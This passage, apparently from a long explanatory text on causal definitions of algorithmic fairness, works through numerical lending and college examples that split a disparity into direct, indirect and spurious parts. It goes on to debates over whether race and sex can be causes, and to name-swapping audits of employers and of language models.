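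Restricting the average to one group can also reveal discrimination that doesn't show up in natural effects. In another example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a startup is biased against younger women and older men. In each age group, the disfavored sex is 20 percentage points less likely to get a job. Half the applicants are young, so the two biases cancel and the natural direct effect is zero. But the women are younger on average than the men. Among women alone, the bias against younger women outweighs the bias in favor of older ones, so being a woman lowers their chance of getting a job by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Being a man lowers the men's chance by the same amount, because more of them are older.

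Even these effects can miss discrimination. If half the women had been young and half older, the direct effect among women would have been zero too. Calculating it separately for each age group reveals the full 20 points. A nonzero direct effect shows that the company responds to sex, but the company may also do so when the effect is zero.

### Adding the parts up

An invented example shows how the three parts make up a gap. A lender's customers belong to two ethnic groups, and the group with A = 1 is younger on average because of when its families immigrated. C = 1 means that an applicant is under 30, M = 1 that the applicant has a temporary job, and Y = 1 that the lender refuses the loan. In the group with A = 0, 30 percent of applicants are under 30, compared with 70 percent in the group with A = 1. The other probabilities are:

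P(M = 1) = 0.3 + 0.2A + 0.2C

P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.1A + 0.2C + 0.3M

The lender refuses 26.8 percent of applicants with A = 0 and 53.2 percent of those with A = 1, a gap of 26.4 percentage points. Three steps lead from the first rate to the second.

| Applicants | Under 30 | In temporary jobs | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with A = 0, as it is | 30% | 36% | 26.8% |
| Same people, if the lender treated them as A = 1 | 30% | 36% | 36.8% |
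| Same people, if they also had the jobs they would have had with A = 1 | 30% | 56% | 42.8% |
| Group with A = 1, as it is | 70% | 64% | 53.2% |

The first step adds 10.0 points, the direct effect, and the second adds 6.0 points, the indirect effect. The third step replaces the people with members of the other group, who differ in age, and adds the remaining 10.4 points. This spurious part makes up 39 percent of the gap. An analysis that used only natural effects would have accounted for only 16.0 points.

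Some of the spurious part passes through a mediator. Younger applicants are more likely to have temporary jobs, so the third step also raises the share of temporary workers from 56 to 64 percent. That increase accounts for 2.4 of the 10.4 points, and the lender's reluctance to lend to young people accounts for the other 8.0. All 10.4 points are spurious because they result from a difference in age that ethnicity did not cause.

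Under assumptions described below, an analyst can calculate the three effects from ordinary records:

DE(0 → 1 | a) = Σ_{c,m} (E[Y | A = 1, m, c] − E[Y | A = 0, m, c]) × P(m | A = 0, c) × P(c | A = a)

IE(0 → 1 | a) = Σ_{c,m} E[Y | A = 0, m, c] × (P(m | A = 1, c) − P(m | A = 0, c)) × P(c | A = a)

SE(0 → 1) = Σ_{c,m} E[Y | A = 0, m, c] × P(m | A = 0, c) × (P(c | A = 1) − P(c | A = 0))

The mediation formula gives the direct and indirect effects, weighted by how common each value of C is in the chosen group. The spurious effect uses the rates for A = 0 throughout and changes only the mix of covariates.

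### Signs

Zhang and Bareinboim call their equation for the observed disparity the causal explanation formula. The version that matches the steps in the table is:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = DE(0 → 1 | 0) − IE(1 → 0 | 0) − SE(1 → 0)

The minus signs have the same origin as the one in Pearl's formula for the total effect. After the first step, the lender is already treating the applicants as A = 1. The formula measures the other two steps backward, from A = 1 to A = 0, and then subtracts them. In the example, IE(1 → 0 | 0) is 0.368 − 0.428 = −0.060, and SE(1 → 0) is 0.428 − 0.532 = −0.104. The sum is therefore:

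0.100 − (−0.060) − (−0.104) = 0.264

A reader who saw a spurious effect of −0.104 might conclude that age differences narrow the gap, when they widen it. The meaning of a sign also depends on how the outcome is coded. Here Y = 1 is a refusal, so a positive gap is bad for the group with A = 1. If Y = 1 meant approval, every sign would be reversed.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The other version of the formula changes the covariates first, then the mediators, and finally the lender's treatment of the applicants:

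E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = SE(0 → 1) + IE(0 → 1 | 1) − DE(1 → 0 | 1)

In the lending example, both versions give 10.0, 6.0 and 10.4 points, because each cause adds a fixed amount whatever the values of the others. This is no longer true if the causes interact. Suppose the lender is especially wary of temporary workers from the group with A = 1, and refuses them 10 points more often than before:

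P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.1A + 0.2C + 0.3M + 0.1AM

The gap grows to 32.8 points, and its division now depends on the order of the steps.

| Order of the steps | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, indirect, spurious | 13.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Indirect, direct, spurious | 15.6 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| Spurious, indirect, direct | 16.4 | 6.0 | 10.4 |

The lender's extra wariness matters more when more applicants have temporary jobs, so the direct step looks larger when it comes last than when it comes first. All three rows describe the same lender and add up to the same gap.

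Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that the division is not unique. They recommend averaging the first two orders, which would give a direct effect of 14.6 points and an indirect effect of 7.0. Averaging avoids favoring one direction of change over the other, but both orders take the spurious step last. Taking it first would reduce the spurious part from 11.2 to 10.4 points.

The order also affects predictions about reform. To estimate the gap that would remain after a reform, Zhang and Bareinboim propose deleting the corresponding part from the formula. In one of their artificial models, the gap of 35.2 points would have fallen to 27.7 without the direct effect, 30.6 without the indirect effect, and 12.1 without the spurious effect. An authority that looked only for unequal treatment would have missed the spurious effect, which was the largest part of the gap. When causes interact, the estimate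 also depends on what replaces the old mechanism, just as the effect of forbidding employers to ask about sex depended on which hiring rates they then applied.

Zhang and Bareinboim also use the formula to define numerically when affirmative action is "narrowly tailored", as American law requires. In the original lending example, ending the direct effect would leave a gap of 16.4 points. A lender that could change only its treatment of ethnicity could narrow this gap by favoring applicants with A = 1. Under their definition, the policy is narrowly tailored as long as the preference does not exceed 16.4 points, because a larger preference would give the other group the higher refusal rate. The definition takes equal refusal rates as the goal, so it allows a preference based on ethnicity to make up for a difference in age.

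### The standard fairness model

To use the formulas, an analyst needs a causal graph. A complete graph requires a decision about every pair of variables, which is difficult when a dataset has dozens of them. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore propose a template, the standard fairness model, which has only four parts:

- the protected attribute A
- the covariates C, which A does not affect
- the mediators M, which A may affect
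- the outcome Y

Arrows run from A and C to both M and Y, and from M to Y. A dashed, two-headed line connects A and C because they may be associated for reasons the model does not explain. For example, China's one-child policy mainly affected cities and raised the ratio of males to females. Sex and place of residence could therefore be associated even though neither causes the other.

Kusner and colleagues would deal with such associations by adding the causes of a protected attribute to the list of protected attributes. Plečko and Bareinboim object that this requires measuring those causes, which datasets rarely include. In the COMPAS data, race is associated with both age and sex, but the dataset has no variables that account for these associations.

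The model assumes that A does not affect anything in C. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects variables in different parts of the graph, except that A and C may share unmeasured causes. For example, if parents' wealth affected both an applicant's job and the lender's decision, it would have to be among the covariates. Otherwise the formulas would give wrong answers, and the data might be enough to determine only a range for each effect.

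The analyst has to place each variable in the right part of the model but does not have to specify any arrows within C or within M. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that these arrows make no difference to the population-wide effects, the effects in each group or the effects at each value of C. For COMPAS, they place age and sex in C and put juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the severity of the charge in M, so the analyst does not have to decide whether a juvenile record affects the current charge.

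### An audit

Plečko and Bareinboim turn the model into a procedure for auditing past decisions, which they call the Fairness Cookbook. It refers to two doctrines of discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact means harming a protected group through a practice that looks neutral. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the variables into A, C, M and Y, and consider whether unmeasured factors connect the parts.
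2. Estimate the direct effect in the group with A = 0, averaged over the two orders, with a 95 percent confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, this is evidence of disparate treatment.
3. Estimate the indirect and spurious effects in the same way. Set aside any that the law excuses as a business necessity. If the interval for one of the others excludes zero, this is evidence of disparate impact.
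4. If an average direct or indirect effect is indistinguishable from zero, test it again at each value of C, in case opposite effects cancel.

Plečko and Bareinboim demonstrate the procedure on 2018 census data about United States government employees, in which men earned $14,000 a year more than women. The covariates are age, race and nationality. The mediators are marital and family status, education and information about the person's work. The direct effect was $9,980 in men's favor, with a margin of error of $1,049, and the indirect effect was $5,126, with a margin of $778. They treat the direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment.

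They report a spurious effect of −$1,675. Their formula subtracts this number, which would make the total $16,781. Adding it gives $13,431, which is much closer to the reported gap, so the sign is probably wrong. If so, differences in age, race and nationality slightly narrow the gap between men and women.

The direct effect is also weaker evidence than the narrow margin of error suggests. It includes every influence of sex that does not pass through a listed mediator. If women had more career interruptions and the data did not record them, any resulting loss of pay would count as direct, even if the employer paid men and women with the same work history equally.

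The same procedure can test a predictor. Plečko and Bareinboim trained an ordinary model on the COMPAS data, along with three models designed to give both racial groups the same average prediction. All three greatly reduced the gap, but direct, indirect and spurious effects remained. This fits their proof that, in a linear model with randomly chosen coefficients, the most accurate predictor with no gap almost never has all three effects equal to zero. Training a model to remove the gap usually makes the effects offset one another.

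### Comparing a generative model with the world

An ordinary predictor takes each applicant's age and job from a file and supplies only the decision. A language model can also invent the applicants. When asked to describe typical borrowers from two ethnic groups, it supplies their ages and jobs from learned associations, which may be wrong. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extends the standard fairness model to cover this case.

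The extended graph has a switch for each part of the model. One switch determines whether A and C come from the real world or from the generative model, another does the same for M, and a third for Y. The analyst calculates the average outcome for any combination of settings by multiplying three factors and adding up the results:

Σ_{c,m} E[Y | a₁, m, c] × P(m | a₂, c) × P(c | a₃)

Each factor can come from either source and can use its own value of A. Switching the factors one at a time shows how the model's disparity differs from the real one. The difference has nine parts, because each of the three switches can alter the direct, indirect and spurious effects. For an ordinary predictor, only the switch for Y changes anything, so six of the nine parts are zero.

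In the lending example, suppose a language model reproduces the lender's refusal rates perfectly but overestimates how much ethnicity affects jobs. In the model, A = 1 raises the probability of a temporary job by 40 points, when the true figure is 20. The model's gap is then 32.4 points instead of 26.4, and the extra 6.0 points all belong to the indirect effect. If the model also overestimates the share of the group with A = 1 who are under 30, at 90 percent instead of 70, this adds 5.2 points to the spurious effect and brings the gap to 37.6. A developer who examined only the refusal rule would miss both errors.

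Plečko applied the method to language models, examining racial disparities in substance abuse and chronic disease and income differences between men and women. The method compares a model with the real world, so a model that reproduced an unjust disparity exactly would show no difference on any of the nine measures. An auditor would have to examine the parts of the disparity itself to find out whether it is acceptable. If causes interact, the nine parts also depend on the order in which the analyst turns the switches.

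### What counts as spurious

A recent analysis of the Adult census dataset shows how much the results depend on sorting the variables correctly. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates most of an audit. The user specifies the protected attribute, the outcome, the covariates and the mediators. The tool then calculates natural effects for the whole population, and defines the spurious effect as the part of the gap that the total effect does not explain. A language model uses these results to write a report in plain English.

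Berarducci and colleagues analyzed the effect of sex on the probability of earning $50,000 or less and presented two versions. Positive numbers mean women are worse off.

| Covariates | Mediators | Gap | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Working hours | About 0.19 | About 0.16 |
| Household role, native country | Working hours, occupation | 0.174 | −0.005 |

In the first version, most of the gap is a direct effect of sex. In the second, 97 percent of the gap is spurious, and almost all of the spurious part comes from household role. Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second version that there is no substantial discrimination and describe the gap as mainly an artifact of household role.

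The data do not support this conclusion. The categories of household role include husband and wife, so the variable depends partly on a person's sex, but in the standard fairness model A cannot affect a covariate. Berarducci and colleagues themselves treat household role as a mediator when they analyze race in the same dataset. Nabi and Shpitser likewise treated marital status in this dataset as an effect of sex and found a large unfair effect.

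The data also include almost no women recorded as husbands, whom the tool needs to estimate the effect of sex among people with the same household role. The tool fills empty categories with artificial counts that amount to an even chance of a high or low income. These counts may be part of the reason the total effect is near zero. They might also explain why the gap itself fell from about 19 to 17 points, since the gap should not depend on the choice of covariates.

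Even when the sorting is correct, the word "spurious" can mislead, because in ordinary English it suggests that the association is not real or does not matter. In the lending example, the spurious part came from a difference in age. Suppose instead that C = 1 means living in a district where banks once refused to lend because of the residents' ethnicity, a practice known as redlining. If the probabilities stay the same, the spurious part is still 10.4 points, but it may now be a result of past discrimination.

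The classification of the 10.4 points depends on which generation faced discrimination. If applicants live in the district because landlords elsewhere turned them away, their own ethnicity affected where they live. The district is then a mediator, and the 10.4 points belong to the indirect effect, which rises from 6.0 to 16.4 points. If banks instead turned away the applicants' grandparents, the grandparents' ethnicity is a common cause of the applicants' ethnicity and where the family lives. Changing only an applicant's ethnicity would leave the family in the same district, so the 10.4 points remain spurious. The spurious part can therefore include disparities caused by discrimination against an earlier generation as well as those caused by accidents of immigration history.

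Neither pair of researchers assumes that spurious effects are harmless. Zhang and Bareinboim speak of "spurious discrimination" and give redlining as an example. Plečko and Bareinboim describe an accounting firm that hires men and women at the same rate because two effects cancel. Women do better than men of the same age on the firm's test, which gives them a 14-point advantage. But older applicants also do better, and the women who apply are younger because many leave the profession early, which puts them at a 14-point disadvantage. The result may be acceptable if these women leave for careers they prefer, but it could reasonably count as unfair if adverse conditions force them out, and the firm's data look the same in both cases.

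Whether the firm or lender is responsible is a further question. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that in the Berkeley case, society may be to blame even if the university is not. A lender could say the same about a district whose boundaries it did not draw, but its critics could answer that it still chooses to use the district in its decisions. In the audit procedure, this disagreement becomes a choice about whether to set the spurious effect aside. In the census example, the imaginary data scientist sets aside the effects of age, race and nationality together, although someone might accept a difference due to age and object to one due to race.

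An auditor can avoid this by dividing the spurious effect among the covariates, as Berarducci and colleagues do for household role and native country. A lender could then defend the share that comes from age separately from the share that comes from the district. But the shares depend on the order in which the analyst adds the covariates, so the lender and its critics could each choose an order that suits them.

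## What it means to change a person's race or sex

Every causal definition of fairness compares the actual world with one in which the protected attribute A has a different value. But no one can turn a woman who has applied to Berkeley into a man, and some critics doubt that "had she been a man" describes any definite situation. If they are right, the effects of A have no clear meaning, so better data would not help.

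### No causation without manipulation

The oldest version of the objection comes from statisticians who think of causes as treatments in an experiment. They define a treatment's effect on a patient as the difference between the patient's outcomes with and without it. This requires that the patient could receive either and still be the same patient. Paul Holland argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that race and sex cannot be causes in this sense, because someone with a different race or sex would no longer be the same unit of study. His and Donald Rubin's slogan for this position was "no causation without manipulation". For Holland, "she did well on the exam because she is a woman" can mean only that women did better on it than men.

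Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that timing is a further difficulty. In a drug trial, researchers can record patients' age and weight before the treatment and compare similar patients. But people have a race from birth, so their education, income and accent come later. Controlling for these removes part of the effect researchers want to measure, but otherwise they cannot separate race from everything that followed from it.

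The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup and goes around New York as "Mr. White". A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a banker lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. The makeup changes what the shopkeeper and the banker see, but Murphy's schooling, manner and humor still come from a life lived as a black man, so he is not the man he would have been if he had been born white.

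Pearl rejects the slogan in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, calling it a dogma that has led to a "cultural prohibition" on describing sex or race as causes. In his framework, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone could change it. The moon, for example, causes the tides although no one can move it. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that it doesn't matter whether anyone could change race in practice, but she argues that a change of race alone can't be coherently described, even in imagination.

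### The constructivist argument

She starts from the constructivist theory of race, which is widely accepted among social scientists. On this view, slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregation created racial categories, which do not reflect natural divisions between people. Skin color is only a sign people use to assign one another to a category. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to sex and to the causal graphs used in fairness research.

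They first distinguish what causes a thing from what constitutes it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the rock and the window exist separately. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule rather than cause it. Causes and constituents are easy to confuse because either can answer a "why" question. "Why is John Catholic?" can be about his upbringing or about what makes him count as a Catholic.

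Modularity is the assumption that one equation in a causal model can change while the others stay the same. The Berkeley model has one equation for department choice and another, f_Y, for admission. To calculate the natural direct effect of a change from man to woman, the analyst puts A = 1 into f_Y together with M(0), the department the applicant would have chosen as a man. This assumes that the committee would still respond to women and to departments exactly as f_Y describes.

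Modularity fails when one variable partly constitutes another. Suppose a graph has a node for being Catholic, with arrows to attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible. If these arrows were modular, all Catholics could switch from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a temple without changing what being Catholic means or any of its other effects. The same would be true if they stopped believing in the resurrection of Christ. But these changes would produce a different religion. Once the analyst separates the beliefs and practices from being Catholic, no "Catholic" node remains whose direct effect could be measured.

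Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is similar. In the Berkeley graph, men's and women's different choices of department are effects of sex. In their view, many such patterns are part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. Mathematics is "a male-y thing", both because more men apply to study it and because people associate it with men. If these patterns are part of what sex is, an analyst cannot hold department choice fixed and change sex alone. In a world where as many women as men applied to mathematics departments, sex would mean something different, and the committee might respond to it differently.

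An analyst could avoid this by defining A as a purely physical trait, such as chromosomes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer with an example about earlobes. Suppose a member of an admissions committee rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The graph has an arrow from earlobes to admission, just like the arrow for the direct effect of sex. The decision is irrational and unkind, but discrimination law exists to prevent wrongs like sex discrimination, because sex already affects people's careers and standing in many other ways. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, earlobes might need legal protection too. Reducing sex to a physical trait therefore makes it easier to vary but removes the reason for singling out its effects.

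Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination is a thick ethical concept, not a causal quantity. Such a concept both describes an act and judges it, as "cowardice" does. To apply the concept of discrimination, people need to know what the social categories mean and have a view about what is fair. Suppose a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for jobs in identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers. A skirt means something different on a man, so whether this is sex discrimination depends on what employers may reasonably expect men to wear.

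Her concern is partly practical. Kohler-Hausmann submitted an expert report in one of a set of New York cases in which federal agents had recruited people to rob drug houses that did not exist, and then arrested them. None of the 95 defendants in these cases was white. A judge refused even to order the government to disclose evidence about how it had chosen its targets, partly because the defendants had not identified a white person who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers but had not become a target. Kohler-Hausmann argues that courts demand such comparisons because they think of race as something that can be isolated from everything else.

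Other writers have applied the argument to particular causal definitions. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a blog post, notes that Pearl's reading of the Carson ruling reduces race to skin type. Phenomenal World (2019) considered whether path-specific methods could avoid the objection, since they can count some of race's social consequences as unfair. These methods still begin by switching race between white and black at the top of a causal diagram.

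The constructivist argument leaves open the large question of how to tell a part of a social category from one of its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they do not examine the philosophical methods for deciding this. Some cases seem clear. Attending Mass is plausibly part of being Catholic, but a low test score caused by a poorly funded school does not seem to be part of being Black. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would add that exceptions do not settle the matter, since a Catholic who stops attending Mass does not change what Catholicism is.

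But that answer also limits the objection. In counterfactual fairness, the imagined change is to one applicant, and society, with all its meanings, stays as it was. Modularity is much less plausible when the imagined change affects everyone, as in Pearl's estimate of the hiring gap that would remain if women had the same qualifications as men. Such a reform could change how employers see women, and the old hiring rates would then be a poor predictor of the new ones.

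### Which counterfactual world

Even if race can vary, someone has to decide what else varies with it. On this question, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, draw on the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. In Lewis and Stalnaker's account, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true if Y happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which X happens. Similarity is hard to judge. Many people would accept that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, even though a world with a nuclear holocaust is drastically different from ours. Lewis proposed rules for ranking worlds, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, but these are of little use for social categories.

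In a structural causal model, the equations determine what else changes when a person's race or sex is changed, so there is no need to rank possible worlds by similarity. Pearl justifies this approach by arguing that people share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people in different social positions may have different models, and that choosing among them has ethical consequences.

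The earlier example of a college entrance test shows how much can depend on this choice. The applicant with A = 1 scored 67, three points short of the 70 needed for admission, after losing 8 points to worse schooling. Suppose 6 of those points were lost to worse primary schools and 2 to worse secondary schools.

| When A changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| On the application form | 67 | Rejected |
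| At the start of secondary school | 69 | Rejected |
| At birth | 75 | Admitted |

The college's rule is unfair to this applicant only if the change happens at birth. That timing is the closest to what Kusner and colleagues intend, because they recompute everything that A affects. But even a change at birth is ambiguous, because A = 0 doesn't specify whether the child has the same parents and address but a different skin color, or is born into a different family with more money.

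Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask which theory of race would make these counterfactuals possible. Racial skeptics deny that races exist, so there would be no race to change. Constructivists keep the concept of race to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that the concept can be varied apart from that purpose. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may be compatible only with the view that race is a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated.

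This conclusion does not follow, because a constructivist can accept that society might have classified the same person differently. Kohler-Hausmann cites research by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner (2012), who found that how others classify a person's race can change over time. Successful people became more likely to be seen as white, and unsuccessful people as Black. The finding does create a different problem for the causal graphs in this literature. If success affects racial classification, the graphs should also have an arrow from income or employment back to A, but most do not.

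Part of Kasirzadeh and Smart's criticism concerns a version of counterfactual fairness that holds everything except race fixed, which Kusner and colleagues' definition does not do. Their better question is how a designer would know which features do not depend on race. They recommend that designers state openly what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and what they lose by representing race as a variable.

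### Splitting race into components

Kusner and colleagues anticipate the objection that race and sex cannot be causes and call it "counterproductive". They regard an intervention on A as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if no one could carry them all out together. For race, these might include changes to a person's name, school and neighborhood. They cite *Race and Sex Are Causes* (2014), a commentary by Clark and Madelyn Glymour, to support the idea that plausible chains of causes from A to Y are enough to make unfairness real.

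The shorthand works only if people agree on what it stands for. In the college example, one modeler might include both primary and secondary schools in the change and add 8 points to the scores of applicants with A = 1, while another might include only secondary schools and add 2. Each predictor would be unfair under the other modeler's interpretation, although both modelers would write the counterfactual as A = 0.

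Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements and propose that researchers choose one that is relevant to their question and that they can change, such as a name, a dialect or a neighborhood. Kilbertus and colleagues use a similar strategy to define proxy discrimination. The effect of one element is more clearly defined than the effect of race, but it is also smaller, and the effects of separate elements need not add up to the effect of the whole. Kohler-Hausmann objects that each element has its effect only because of its place in the bundle. If people no longer associated a name with being Black, employers would have no racial reason to respond to it.

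Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they study differences in health. They often regress a health outcome on race and socioeconomic status, and interpret the coefficient on race as the effect of race. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, offer an interpretation that does not require changing anyone's race. Under certain conditions, the coefficient is the inequality that would remain if socioeconomic status early in life had the same distribution in each racial group.

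For an invented example, let H be a health score and M family income in childhood, in tens of thousands of dollars:

H = 80 − 4A + 2M + U

Suppose U averages zero in both groups, and average family income is $50,000 in the group with A = 0 and $30,000 in the group with A = 1. The average health scores are then 90 and 82, a gap of 8 points. If the second group had the same incomes as the first, its average would rise to 86 and the gap would shrink to 4, the size of the coefficient on race. This imagined intervention changes incomes, which a government can do, and uses race only to identify the groups.

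This answer is useful for designing health policy, but Kohler-Hausmann questions it because the relationship between race and health might not stay the same after such a large change in incomes. The answer also can't be used to defend counterfactual fairness, because it describes a gap between groups, not how any individual would have fared as a member of another race.

### Changing only what the decision-maker perceives

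Rubin later helped develop a way to study race that was consistent with his slogan. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study how other people perceive a person's traits rather than the traits themselves. The unit of study is the decision-maker, such as an employer, and the treatment is the race the employer perceives. A researcher can vary this perception by changing the name on a file, while the employer stays the same.

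This also solves the timing problem. Greiner explains in *Timing Is Everything* that the treatment naturally begins when the decision-maker first perceives the applicant's race. Researchers can hold constant anything that happened earlier, including the applicant's education. The method therefore leaves out any disadvantage that race caused before the encounter. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that this depends on being willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for earlier events.

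A lawsuit against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, shows why the timing matters. The Justice Department accused the sheriff's office of discriminating against Latinos, and its expert analyzed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected what happened after a stop. In 2015 the judge found this evidence insufficient, partly because the expert had not controlled for factors such as how serious the driver's conduct was. But officers assess that conduct after seeing the driver. If they judge the same behavior more harshly in Latinos, controlling for their assessments would hide some of the discrimination.

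Kohler-Hausmann lists the assumptions this approach needs. Decision-makers must have a single, shared idea of each race, and it must not matter whether they learn an applicant's race from a name, a face or a voice. One decision-maker's choice must also not depend on which applicants the others see. Her deeper objection is that employers do not see an applicant's qualifications separately from race.

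Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) develop this point in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, arguing that perceptions of race and of other features partly constitute each other. Suppose a police officer sees a driver reach toward the glove compartment and perceives the movement as threatening only if the driver is Black. Researchers cannot change the perceived race while keeping the perception of the movement the same. They could count the sense of threat as an effect of perceiving race, which seems reasonable here. But they would also need to decide whether to count every other perception this way, and each decision could change the estimated effect.

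### Name-swapping experiments on employers

Greiner and Rubin's approach closely matches experiments that social scientists have run for decades. Researchers send employers fictitious applications, assign the names at random, and compare the responses.

In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 résumés. Some had distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and others distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers responded to 9.65 percent of the résumés with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names, so an applicant with a Black name had to send about 50 percent more applications to get the same number of replies.

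*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, 2022) describes a much larger experiment, which sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest U.S. companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance that an employer would make contact by 2.1 percentage points. The worst fifth of the companies were responsible for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. On average, companies contacted men and women at similar rates, but some favored men and others favored women.

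Let S be the name on an application and x everything else in it. These experiments estimate the average of

Y(S = 1, x) − Y(S = 0, x)

over the résumés that the researchers chose to send. This is a controlled direct effect of the name, with the rest of the application held fixed. Because the names are random, the estimate does not depend on a causal model of applicants' lives, and no one has to imagine a person born into another race. For the question of whether employers treat the same application differently, this is very strong evidence.

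In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, S. Michael Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to recognize a name as Black if it was common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. When experiments use the most recognizable names to signal race, those names may therefore signal class too.

An employer may also interpret the rest of the application differently depending on the name. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a high school diploma. In a city with segregated schools, an employer may assume that a Black applicant's diploma comes from a worse school. The researcher could name a mostly white school on both résumés, but the employer might then make other assumptions about the Black applicant. Bertrand and Mullainathan's results are consistent with her concern. A better résumé raised the response rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent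 for Black names.

Kohler-Hausmann nevertheless accepts that these experiments can provide evidence of discrimination. In her view, they are persuasive because most people agree that applicants with the credentials on these résumés deserve the same treatment whatever their race. She does not think the experiments isolate the effect of race.

### Name-swapping experiments on language models

Researchers can run the same test more thoroughly on a language model, because the model can score a résumé separately under each name. An employer who has read the résumé under one name cannot judge it afresh under another. Apart from any randomness in the model's output, the researcher sees both potential outcomes for the same résumé.

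In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They randomized the applicants' apparent race and sex. The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar qualifications, but lower scores to Black men. These differences could change an applicant's chance of getting the job by about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the score required.

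In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found larger effects in a more realistic setting. Earlier work had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate could eliminate its bias. When Karvonen and Marks added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a requirement to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, the anti-discrimination instructions stopped working. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favoring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models could also infer a candidate's background from subtler clues, such as the college attended, so removing the name would not necessarily hide it.

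The two audits found opposite results for Black men. Both used models that companies have since replaced, but the disagreement still suggests that a name-swapping result applies to a particular model, prompt and set of résumés, and may not carry over to others.

### Why a name swap does not test counterfactual fairness

Researchers who study text classifiers often call this kind of test counterfactual fairness. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Sahaj Garg, Vincent Perot and colleagues (2019) examined classifiers that detect toxic comments. Such a classifier might label "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". Their measure, counterfactual token fairness, requires a classifier f to give nearly the same score to a text x and any version x′ that differs only in its identity words:

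|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. They recognized that the swap sometimes changes the meaning. "That's so gay" is an insult, but "That's so straight" usually isn't.

This is a sensible requirement for a toxicity filter, but it differs from Kusner and colleagues' definition. A word swap leaves the rest of the text unchanged, even if the author's group membership affected it. Suppose a filter treats expressions from one dialect as toxic. If the author of a flagged comment had belonged to another group, they might have written it in a different dialect, and the filter might not have flagged it. The filter would still pass the word-swapping test as long as it ignored identity words.

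The college example shows that either test can pass a rule that the other fails. The table gives the results for the applicant who scored 67, under the original rule and the version that corrects for worse schooling.

| Rule | Actual decision | Only the entry for A changes | A changes from birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit at 70 | Rejected | Rejected | Admitted |
| Add 8 points if A = 1, then admit at 70 | Admitted | Rejected | Admitted |

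The first rule passes the swapping test but violates counterfactual fairness. The second satisfies counterfactual fairness but fails the swapping test, because it uses A to correct for the applicant's worse schooling. An auditor who relied on swaps would approve the first rule, which preserves the effects of worse schools, and object to the second, which removes them. Someone who thinks colleges should treat identical files identically would agree with the auditor, but that is a view about direct effects.

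The same operation appeared in a lawsuit that accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. The plaintiffs' expert fitted a statistical model to Harvard's decisions and considered an Asian American man with a 25 percent chance of admission. Kohler-Hausmann reports that, according to the model, his chance would be more than 36 percent if Harvard treated him as white, more than 75 percent as Hispanic, and more than 95 percent as African American, with all his other characteristics unchanged. These figures describe how admissions varied with the entry for race in a model, not what his grades or activities would have been if he had grown up as a member of another group.

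### Changing one thing at a time in Bostock

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the United States Supreme Court used a similar test to interpret the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to fire people because of their sex. The employees in the case said they had been fired for being gay or transgender. The decision applies nationwide, unlike the Carson ruling, which came from a single appeals court.

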